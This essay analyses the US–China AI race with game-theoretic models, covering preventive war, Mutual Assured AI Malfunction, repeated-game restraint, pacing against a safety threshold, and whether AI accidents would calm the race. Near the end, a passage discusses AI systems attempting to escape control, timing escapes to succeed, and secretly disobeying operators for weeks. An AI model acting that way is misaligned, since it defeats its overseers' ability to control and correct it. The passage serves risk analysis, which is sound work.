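Political scientists call the difficulty a commitment problem. James Fearon set it out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War destroys things both sides value, so both should prefer some settlement to fighting. But if power is about to shift, the rising state would have to promise not to use its future strength to demand better terms, and nobody could hold it to that promise once it was strong.

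Suppose that two states are dividing something worth 100, that in peace they split it according to each side's chance of winning a war, and that a war would leave each side 10 worse off. Today the odds are even. Each state gets 50 in peace and could expect 40 from war, so neither attacks. Then one state learns that its chance of winning a war will soon fall to 10 per cent because of its rival's AI. It can now expect 40 from attacking immediately but only 10 from waiting.

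The leader would promise the laggard 45, because the remaining 55 is better than the 40 the leader could expect from war. But the laggard knows that the leader can insist on 90 once it is dominant. So they fight a war, even though both would have done better under the promised split. If the laggard's odds were going to slip only to 45 per cent, it would wait, since 45 is more than the 40 it could expect from fighting now.

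The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. A rising state can appease a declining one with concessions along the way if power shifts slowly, but it may have too little to offer before a large and sudden shift.

Whether AI will shift power this far and this fast is in dispute, and Fearon doubts it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents several views in separate chapters. In his chapter, Fearon argues that AGI would not make possible a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. He says the task is too complex and nobody could test the plan in real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional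 military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the laggard in the example would keep much of its bargaining power and have less to fear from waiting.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the shift will be sudden. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with some fields moving much faster than others. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that a state with AGI would have to convert it into wealth and power, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

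The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that the gap between the two countries' best models, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, has narrowed to about two or three, even as the United States tightened export controls on chips. The narrowing is evidence against a long monopoly, but weaker evidence against a sudden shift, since automated research could make a two-month lead worth far more than it is now.

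A state can also start a preventive war over a shift that was never going to happen. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of its real power. Miles Brundage warns in his chapter that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon's technical arguments would prevent such a war only if the frightened government had heard and believed them.

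According to Mazarr, neither government currently thinks this way. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading and using AI matters as much as having the best model. He allows that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. If he is right, *k* is low today but could rise very quickly.

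### Root's sequence of models

Root's models are relevant to whether fear of attack could calm the race. In the first, the two countries sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The repeated-play result is surprising because the threat of later punishment often helps cooperation.

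Root last adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and proliferation. Only these risks could make room for cooperation, which he sees as supporting nonproliferation. In the terms used above, wonder weapons enlarge the prize, preemptive strikes are a source of *k*, and the cumulative risks belong mostly to *c*. The sequence suggests that fear of attack alone does not calm a race, and that both countries must face a threat regardless of who wins. Root uses this order to explain the factors, though, and in reality they could arrive together or in a different order.

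### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues forecast that the late stage will be a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, through anything from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres. If the leader loses control of a superintelligence, its rivals' survival is at risk, and if it keeps control, they face an overwhelmingly powerful opponent. The paper expects states to behave this way even if none of them adopts MAIM as a doctrine.

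The threat of sabotage differs from *k* because it applies to a country that races alone. In Table 7, racing alone is worth 6 more than mutual restraint. If sabotage would reduce the racer's payoff by 20, a 30 per cent chance of it cancels that advantage, and any higher chance makes restraint the better choice. Yielding to a racing rival is already better than racing too, so a threat that strong would change the game from chicken to harmony.

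However, a rival that carries out its threat to sabotage the leader may start a war, and that risk puts the two sides in a new game of chicken. The leader wants to press on without being attacked, and the rival wants the leader to stop. Each might back down rather than fight, but wants the other to believe it won't back down.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is a RAND review of the proposal, and Mazarr restates its main objections. One is that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe.

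Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer with their ladder of escalation. A state can begin with spying and covert sabotage, and move up to open attacks only if the project continues. Those first steps would do the state much less harm than a war, so a threat to take them is easier to believe. But a small attack may only delay the project, and it shows the leader where its defences are weak.

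Covert sabotage is also hard to trace. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that this undermines any attempt to deter attacks by threatening punishment. The saboteur runs less risk, which makes its threat more credible still. But a government whose training run failed for ordinary reasons might blame its rival and retaliate for an attack that never took place.

Another objection is that no government's intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to supply some of the missing information. Inspections would help, but two governments that let each other's inspectors into their most secret laboratories would already have solved much of their problem and would need the threat less.

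Even with perfect intelligence about a rival's AI project, a government would not know when to act. If capability grows in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, there is no obvious point at which an ordinary project becomes a bid for dominance. Two governments could agree on an arbitrary red line, as long as both could observe whether it had been crossed. Without such an agreement, each would have to guess where the other's line was.

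*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, another LessWrong post, goes further and claims that MAIM fails to settle into a Nash equilibrium. This is too strong as a general claim, since every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise. Chicken has three, but each side prefers a different one, and neither can tell from the payoffs which to expect. The post's other objection, that so much uncertainty raises the risk of miscalculation, is much harder to answer.

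### Does the threat steady the race or bring the danger forward?

According to Mazarr, MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other, so each could safely wait. The first LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives illustrative payoffs for that standoff. If the other side doesn't strike, a side loses 2 by striking and nothing by refraining. If the other side does strike, a side loses 4 by striking as well and 5 by refraining, because a first strike slightly weakens the enemy's retaliation. This is an assurance game, and it becomes a harmony game if both sides' ability to retaliate is perfectly secure.

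MAIM has no such safety, because it depends on each side being able to disable the other's project in time. A leader that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to block the strike. The rival can't tell how near that point is, so it has to act early. The leader knows this, which gives it a reason to hide its work or to hurry through the months when it is exposed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes.

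In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states know little about their rivals' capabilities and intentions. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Holding both countries just below the threshold would lengthen it, which is another reason to worry about a standoff. Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, since it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. If he is right, a delay caused by the threat of sabotage could be very valuable, provided that somebody used it to make the technology safer. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to be permanent, so their proposal should be judged partly by what the two countries do with the delay.

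Mazarr would rather remove the temptation to attack. He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. He also wants them to invest in better intelligence, keep up with each other's advances, and disperse and harden their AI infrastructure. He accepts that the promises alone would not be enough, because the countries trust each other too little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience ahead of both winning the race and slowing it down. But Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hardening a project will not remove the threat of sabotage.

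Resilience suits a gradual shift, which is what Mazarr expects. A laggard that is losing ground slowly, and is confident that nobody can cripple it overnight, has little reason to attack. If the shift were sudden and decisive, hardened data centres might make matters worse, because a laggard that could no longer stop the project with a cyberattack would have to choose between submission and a much larger war. MAIM is most useful in this case because it offers limited sabotage as an alternative to that war. But a sudden shift also gives a government the least time to find out what its rival is doing, so the threat of sabotage would probably move the most dangerous moment to some point before the threshold.

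## Does cooperation become harder to sustain as transformative AI gets closer?

A country that races can expect its rival to race in return. This punishment is much milder than sabotaging data centres. But it deters racing only while enough rounds of the game remain, and the arrival of transformative AI could end the game early.

### Why the last round matters

Suppose two countries play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, and both know it. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both race. Holding back in the ninth round can't change that, so both race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. If the number of rounds is unlimited or unknown, there is no known last round to reason back from. The folk theorem shows that cooperation can then last, provided both sides care enough about future payoffs.

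The race to AGI has features of both cases. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but Abraham and colleagues treat its arrival as a one-time event that ends the game. Their repeated model combines the one-shot game with a series of rounds that may stop at any moment.

In each round, AGI arrives with probability *q*. (Earlier sections used *q* for a country's confidence in its rival.) If AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, with its racing gain *G* and shared catastrophe cost *c*. If it does not, they receive payoffs from ordinary AI progress and play again. These payoffs are *m* each if both restrain themselves, *d* each if both race, and *f* for a country that races alone.

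Each country again threatens to race permanently after the first defection, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. A country that defects has a head start for only one round, because its rival races from the next round on. The head start is worth *G* only if AGI arrives in that round, so it is worth *qG* on average. If AGI does not arrive, the country still gets *f* for that round, instead of the *d* it would get if both raced.

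Against this, the country gives up *m* − *d* in every round before AGI arrives, and the expected number of such rounds is (1 − *q*)/*q*. It also bears the whole of *c*, because the race it started will still be going on when somebody builds AGI. Restraint holds if

*c* + ((1 − *q*)/*q*)(*m* − *d*) > *qG* + (1 − *q*)(*f* − *d*).

The left side is the loss from breaking the peace and the right side is the gain. The table uses the invented values *G* = 10, *c* = 4, *m* = 2, *d* = 1.5 and *f* = 3.

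Table 9. Restraint in the repeated RAND model as AGI gets closer

| Chance of AGI per round (*q*) | Expected rounds until AGI | Cost of racing | Gain from racing | Does restraint hold? | *c* needed for restraint to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 13.5 | 1.9 | Yes | none |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.0 | 3.2 | Yes | above 1.2 |
| 0.35 | about 3 | 4.9 | 4.5 | Yes | above 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 5.75 | No | above 5.25 |
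| 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 10.0 | No | above 10 |

Restraint fails once *q* passes about 0.39, at which point the countries expect AGI in roughly two and a half rounds. A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. If that takes six months, restraint fails when AGI is about 15 months away. If it takes one month, restraint can last until AGI is less than three months away.

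The last row is the one-shot game, where restraint requires the danger, *c*, to exceed *G*. With more rounds to come, a smaller *c* is enough. But restraint still depends on the danger as well as the threat of retaliation. If *c* were zero, restraint would fail at a *q* of about 0.15, and if *c* were 8, it would last until *q* reached about 0.78.

Restraint still depends on the threat of retaliation. If each country picked a speed at the start and never reacted to the other, restraint would fail at every value of *q* in this example, because a country racing alone would get 1 more than under mutual restraint in every round before AGI and 6 more when AGI arrived.

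### When both sides can see the end coming

Abraham and colleagues list their fixed *q* among the model's limitations. If *q* is rising, restraint may fail well before the turning point. Suppose *q* is 0.05 today, but both governments know that it will jump to 0.5 in two years and that both will race from then on. In the last round before the jump, holding back can't preserve future cooperation, so both race then too. By the same argument as for the tenth round, they also race in every earlier round.

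Uncertainty about the date weakens this reasoning, because neither side knows which round is the last safe one. A precise forecast of when AGI will arrive could therefore be harmful if both governments believed it, even if it was accurate.

The model also assumes that racing does not bring AGI any closer. If it does, mutual restraint keeps *q* low, which helps make restraint easier to sustain. A race would raise *q* and make it harder to return to restraint later.

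AGI might not end the cooperation game. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races, which are only one possible path for AI.

If the country that lost the race soon had similar systems, the two would keep trading and competing, and each could still punish the other for having raced. The prospect of these future dealings (the "shadow of the future") would stop discouraging a race only if the winner no longer needed to care what the loser did.

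### Short races and long races

Evolutionary models reach a similar result without assuming that anyone reasons backwards. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 AI developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most. Each race has a set number of steps, each of which brings a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Unsafe developers spend nothing on safety and, in the main example, move 1.5 times as fast, but they risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned.

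Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe. Conditionally safe developers start safely and then copy their rival's previous move. This is a milder version of the grim trigger, because they return to safety after their rival does.

The prize for winning the race is 10,000, and the benefit per step is 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize averages 100 per step, so winning is almost all that matters. If it takes a million steps, the prize averages only 0.01 per step, and the regular benefits matter far more.

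An earlier version of the paper, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), finds that when the risk of disaster is 75 per cent, unsafe developers make up 81 per cent of the population on average in the short race, but only 13 to 20 per cent in the long one, depending on how well unsafe work is monitored. A conditionally safe developer that switches after the first step has fallen behind for good in a short race, but in a long race it has lost only one step's benefit out of a million.

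Enough danger produces safe behaviour even in the short race. With unsafe developers moving 1.5 times as fast, there are three cases:

- If the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads, and the developers are better off on average than if all were safe.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development still spreads.
- Above 78 per cent, safe development spreads.

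These thresholds are the same whether or not the population includes conditionally safe developers, so reciprocity makes no difference in the short race. The middle range grows when more than two developers compete, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

We can infer little about real AI from the thresholds. In the main version of the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it, although the short-race results still hold when the harm is shared. The comparison between short and long races is more useful, and it led Han and colleagues to warn that advertising AGI as imminent might speed up the race and weaken safety, since developers act on how long they believe the race will be.

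### A danger that grows with distance from safety

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no finish line, and the level of danger can change. Its players are two profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* that is less than 1, so a firm at full speed pulls away from it. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because a system already above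 the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. In the racing equilibrium both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium they move along the threshold together at speed *g*, and if one is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up.

The authors summarise the rising danger as a single effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold equally costly. What matters is how this compares with the extra profit growth from racing:

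- If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Below this level of hazard, both prefer a race to mutual pacing, and pacing cannot last. This is deadlock.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both prefer mutual pacing, but racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing does not. A firm with a small lead would gain by slowing to the threshold's speed for a while, since the leader alone determines the danger.

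In the middle range, whether a firm benefits from slowing down depends on what its rival does next. In one of the paper's examples, a firm on the threshold has a small lead and lets its rival catch up. If both then pace, they stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing immediately.

The firms also cannot sustain pacing if they are already too far above the threshold. Safety would take so long to catch up that they would rather keep racing than lose growth and remain in danger while they wait.

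For two governments concerned mainly with relative power, β would be close to α, because neither would gain much from advancing together. The range in which only racing is possible would then almost disappear. Governments may also count deaths and other losses that are not reflected in a firm's profits, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

### Why faster safety research may not be enough

Faster safety research raises *g*, so a racing firm gains less ground over a pacing one. With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard that is always 0.3 above the threshold, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when *g* is 0.5, and only racing is possible. When *g* is 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes possible too. When *g* is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

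The result is less encouraging if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Faster safety research then also slows the growth of the danger, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. The gain from racing shrinks faster than the danger, which helps pacing, but a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, it survives if the hazard rises by less than about 4 per unit of distance.

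Safety research can therefore make pacing possible, but two firms that each expect the other to race may keep racing even though both would prefer to pace.

### Hidden progress

Retaliation works only if a country can see that its rival has started to race, and a delay in responding matters more as AGI gets closer. In the RAND example, when *q* is 0.05, restraint can be sustained even if the rival takes eight rounds to respond. When *q* is 0.2, it can be sustained with a delay of two rounds but not three.

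Fudenberg and Koh study the same problem by assuming that a firm keeps its new models internal for a fixed time before deploying them. During that time, the firm can race unseen and build a lead. Once its rival races too, both move at full speed, so the lead is permanent. The table applies their formulas with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

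Table 10. How much hidden progress pacing can survive

| Hazard | Equilibria when all progress is visible | Longest delay that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Racing only | none |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | Racing or pacing | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing only | any |

Transparency matters most in the middle rows. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms would race even if they could see everything. At 1.2, a firm would do worse by racing even if its rival never found out. However, mutual racing remains an equilibrium when models are hidden, so the firms could still get stuck in it.

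The paper suggests that firms could let outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, track their internal research. Governments would need a similar arrangement for secret state projects, and that would be much harder to set up. The model also assumes that a system does no harm before deployment. If an internal system could escape or cause an accident, hidden progress would expose the rival to a danger it could not see.

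More transparency does not always help. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm fears that its rival may be of a type that never stops.

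Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon notice and follow. But it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until its rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is reasonable. The firms can stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Where trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, while a large one would help.

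### A nearer finish and a nearer danger

The RAND model suggests that cooperation gets harder as AGI approaches, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests that it gets easier as AI becomes more dangerous. These results are compatible because the models make different assumptions. In the RAND model, the end of the race gets closer while the danger stays the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger can grow, but nobody can win, and the game ends only if there is a disaster.

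The connection is clearer if the two firms choose once and for all between racing and pacing, and the hazard is constant. In the middle range, this choice is a prisoner's dilemma, and firms can sustain pacing only if each can see and respond to the other's moves. Above the upper cutoff, the choice is an assurance game, like the one-shot RAND model when *c* exceeds *G*, and firms can sustain pacing without threatening to retaliate.

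Transformative AI may bring both changes at once. Suppose that *q* rises from 0.05 to 0.5 in the RAND example while *c* rises from 1 to 4. Restraint holds at first but then fails, even though the danger has quadrupled, because *c* would need to exceed 5.25. If *c* later reaches 12, restraint can hold even in a round that both countries know is the last. Backward induction from a final race then no longer applies, because the countries need not race in the final round. Each country would still have to be more than 83 per cent confident that the other would hold back.

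Cooperation is most fragile when governments believe AGI is only a few rounds away but do not yet believe the danger outweighs the gain from racing. Faster detection can help sustain cooperation during that period by shortening each round. Evidence of danger can also help, but only if both governments accept it while there is still time to retaliate.

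## In theory, would a major AI accident calm the race or intensify it?

A warning shot is a visible AI accident or near miss, short of catastrophe, that could change beliefs about the danger. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who want safer AI for often saying "we just have to hope for warning shots". In the one-shot RAND model, an accident can calm the race only if it convinces both governments that the shared catastrophe cost, *c*, exceeds the racing gain, *G*.

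### One accident, several results

Suppose a catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 200, the prize gap is 50 and *G* is 10. Before the accident, both governments think racing carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, so *c* is 4 and both race.

Table 11. Where an accident could leave the two governments

| Believed risk, US | Believed risk, China | *G* | *c*, US | *c*, China | Result |
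|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10 | 4 | 4 | Both race |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 20 | 20 | Assurance game |
| 10% | 4% | 10 | 20 | 8 | China races and the US follows |
| 10% | 10% | 24 | 20 | 20 | Both race |

With *G* at 10, restraint becomes possible only once both governments put the risk above 5 per cent. If both put it at 10 per cent, each would still need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will hold back. In the third row, China still does better by racing, so the United States races too, and the accident changes neither country's behaviour.

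In the last row, the accident also reveals how powerful the systems are. If both governments conclude that first place is worth 120 more than second, *G* rises to 24 and they race even if they believe the risk is 10 per cent. Restraint could now be the better choice only if they believed the risk was above 12 per cent.

How far a government should revise its belief that racing leads to catastrophe depends on how much more likely the accident was if that belief is true. To go from 2 to 10 per cent, the government must think the accident was about 5.4 times as likely if racing leads to catastrophe as if racing is safe. If it thinks the accident was only twice as likely, it should stop at about 4 per cent. The two governments in the third row could therefore have the same facts and reason equally well, and differ only over what the accident was evidence of. A government that thought the accident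 equally likely either way would not change its mind.

### Blame, common knowledge and time

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, lists conditions for a warning shot to produce an effective response. It has to be likely to happen, and to happen early enough. It has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI, and it has to turn them against further AI development instead of making them want more. Somebody also has to have a suitable policy ready.

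The post mostly discusses how a society or its government would respond. For an accident to calm a race between two rival governments, they also have to agree on whom to blame. If a Chinese system causes a disaster and Washington blames Chinese carelessness, American officials may conclude that Chinese AI is dangerous and theirs is not. Hostile use has a similar effect. The post predicts, for example, that if an adversary used AI to attack American infrastructure during a wider crisis, the public would direct its anger at the adversary instead of the technology.

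The change of mind also has to be common knowledge, meaning each government knows the other has changed its mind, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Suppose the accident happens in a secret American laboratory and Chinese spies find out. Both governments now put the risk at 10 per cent, but Washington thinks Beijing has heard nothing and will keep racing. Washington therefore races, and Beijing, which can predict this, races too. Both would have preferred to stop, and a public announcement of the accident might have let them.

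An accident's effect depends on how soon AGI might arrive, because the threat of retaliation can make up for a small change in belief. In the repeated RAND example, if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, restraint requires *c* to exceed only 5.25. The uneven revision in Table 11, which leaves China's *c* at 8, would then be enough to sustain restraint, but it would not be enough if AGI were certain to arrive in the next round.

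An accident can also come too late for any response to help. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a 2024 LessWrong post, distinguishes extinction from the point of no return. People might pass that point without noticing and live happily for a while, so a useful warning has to come before it.

### Tan's case that warning shots will fail

Tan argues that even an accident that convinces everybody will not stop the race. His model starts at the moment when a country could deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the loss to each country if it is not, *I* the leader's investment cost, and *S* the follower's share of the value. The expected payoffs are:

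- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. The payoff from leading minus the payoff from following is (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, suppose that *V* is 20, *D* is 200, *I* is 9, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects to gain 18 from the prize and lose 20 to the risk of catastrophe and 9 to *I*, for a total of −11. The follower expects −20. A country that deploys therefore loses on average, but it would lose 9 more by letting its rival deploy. If an accident leads both countries to double their estimate of *D*, the payoffs fall to −31 and −40, and the difference is still 9.

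With these numbers, a country prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds 10, but expects a net gain only once *V* exceeds about 32. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* doubles, the bottom of the range stays at 10 and the top rises to about 54, so greater danger widens the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss.

An accident might instead change beliefs about *π*, the chance that the system is safe. This does affect the decision, because an unsafe system brings no prize, but the effect is small. If *π* falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the bottom of the range rises only from 10 to 11.25.

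Tan also shows how an accident could speed up the race. If each country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, deploying first has an extra benefit, which he calls the saviour premium. For each country, it equals *D* times the difference between its estimates of the two systems' chances of being safe. If a country puts its own system's chance at 92 per cent and its rival's at 90, the premium is 4. After an accident that it blames on the rival's poor standards, it might lower the rival's chance to 80 per cent, and the premium would rise to 24. If it concluded instead that both systems were 10 points less safe, the premium would stay at 4. A higher *D* also raises the premium, so the governments most afraid of a catastrophe could be in the greatest hurry, if each trusted its own engineers more than its rival's.

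### The missing outcome

Tan compares leading with following, and in both cases somebody deploys. Suppose the two countries could also both wait, an outcome we value at 0. If both try to deploy, assume each has an even chance of leading.

Table 12. Tan's payoffs with mutual waiting added (*V* = 20, *D* = 200)

| | China waits | China deploys |
|---|---|---|
| US waits | 0, 0 * | −20, −11 |
| US deploys | −11, −20 | −15.5, −15.5 * |

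This is an assurance game. Each country does better to wait if it is more than about 29 per cent confident that the other will wait. If *D* were 50, deploying alone would be worth 4 instead of −11, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. An accident that raised both countries' estimates of *D* from 50 to 200 would therefore make restraint possible, just as a rise in *c* does in the RAND model. When the model lets both countries wait, Tan's suicide region is the range in which they would both do so if they trusted each other enough.

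Tan says the model of Abraham and colleagues describes the situation before a race begins, while in his the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". His conclusion about warning shots therefore holds if nothing a country does can keep its rival from deploying. He makes an exception for cases where reliable monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. The leader can then go back to weighing costs and benefits, and *D* counts again.

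Mutual waiting is also fragile if AGI keeps becoming more valuable. Suppose both countries know that *V* will pass 32 next year and that both will then try to deploy. Each would then expect about 0 from leading and −10 from competing evenly for the lead, so each would rather deploy slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date until *V* is down to 10. A warning shot that raises *D* delays the date when waiting stops being worthwhile, but it does not remove the problem unless safety improves in the meantime or the countries find a way to bind themselves.

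### When the catastrophe cost stops cancelling

The cancellation also fails if a country can lower the total risk by holding back alone. In Tan's model, the follower faces the same danger as the leader, but a country with nobody close behind might test its system for longer. Suppose American restraint would cut the risk from a Chinese deployment from 10 per cent to 6. With *D* at 200, waiting is worth −12 to the United States and leading is worth −11, so the United States still deploys. If an accident doubles *D* to 400, waiting is worth −24 and leading −31, so it waits. This depends on China using the extra time for safety, and a government that distrusts China will probably assume it would not.

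In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster also harms both players, but a higher hazard favours restraint because the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh add that a firm that pauses benefits from its rival's fear. Once the pausing firm stops pushing the frontier forward, the rival can wait for safety to catch up, which protects them both.

In the earlier example where safety advances at half of full speed, an accident that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.3 to 0.6 would make pacing possible. But if it raised the follower's estimate and not the leader's, the follower could slow down without making anyone safer.

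Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs for later work, but the thresholds in their model suggest that one government's fear can be enough to stop both from racing. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and an accident raises the American estimate of *C*, the cost of losing control, to 10 but the Chinese estimate to only 3. The United States then pauses whatever China does. China, knowing this, also pauses, because its estimate is above 1.6, the lower threshold, past which a state prefers to pause if its rival does. If China's estimate stayed at 1, it would race alone.

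A better outcome for the loser also weakens the race. If the follower in Tan's example gets 30 per cent of the value of AGI, a country prefers leading to following only when *V* exceeds 25, and at a *V* of 20 it would rather follow. The loss *D* still cancels out, so a scarier accident would not by itself change that preference. It could help by frightening the two governments into agreeing to share the benefits. Under Tan's formula, the follower must get about 41 per cent for deployment to be postponed until it is worthwhile for the two countries together, and the required share rises with *D*. Tan assumes that the follower's share is close to zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate the loser, and if they are right, the race was weaker than Tan supposes even before the accident.

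Losses that fall only on the racer do not cancel out. Tan proposes that whoever deploys first should have to post money beforehand and forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. In his model, an extra private loss of 100 if the system proves unsafe would raise the bottom of the suicide region from 10 to about 21, enough to stop deployment at a *V* of 20. The private loss would have to be twice *D* to match the interests of both countries. Tan admits that nobody could post that much against an existential catastrophe, and he sees the scheme as most useful for survivable disasters.

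A regulator might impose such a penalty on a company, but no authority could enforce it against the United States or China. Some accidents would have the same effect without a regulator, for example by blacking out the racing country's cities or bringing down its government. I think such an accident is more likely to slow a race than Tan's model suggests, because leaders would learn that racing endangered them at home. They would still have to believe that holding back would keep them safe.

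### Will a warning shot come at all?

Early writing on AI safety often assumed that there would be no useful warning before an existential disaster. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that this assumption has weakened, partly because AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others. It defines a warning shot more narrowly, as a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential disaster.

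Whether AI systems make failed escape attempts depends largely on the order in which they acquire skills. A system that can judge its own chances well has no reason to attempt an escape until it expects to succeed, so its first attempt might succeed. Failed attempts would come from systems that can do harm but are poor at deception or at judging when they will be caught. Such failures seem likely if abilities remain uneven.

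*Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that disasters may happen but will probably come from AI much weaker than superintelligence, and that people might learn the wrong lesson from them. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the trick worked only because the AI was too stupid to notice, and that they should therefore make AI smarter.

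An accident may therefore fail to end the race whether the system that causes it is weak or very capable. If the system is weak, governments may not raise their estimate of *c* for the advanced systems they are racing to build. If it is very capable, they may raise their estimate of the prize as well. The accident most likely to calm the race would show that developers cannot control their best systems, but would not reveal an ability that either country's military wants. An advanced system that secretly disobeyed its operators for weeks might come close, although some officials would notice its skill at concealment, which a military might want.

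### Will anyone recognise it and act?

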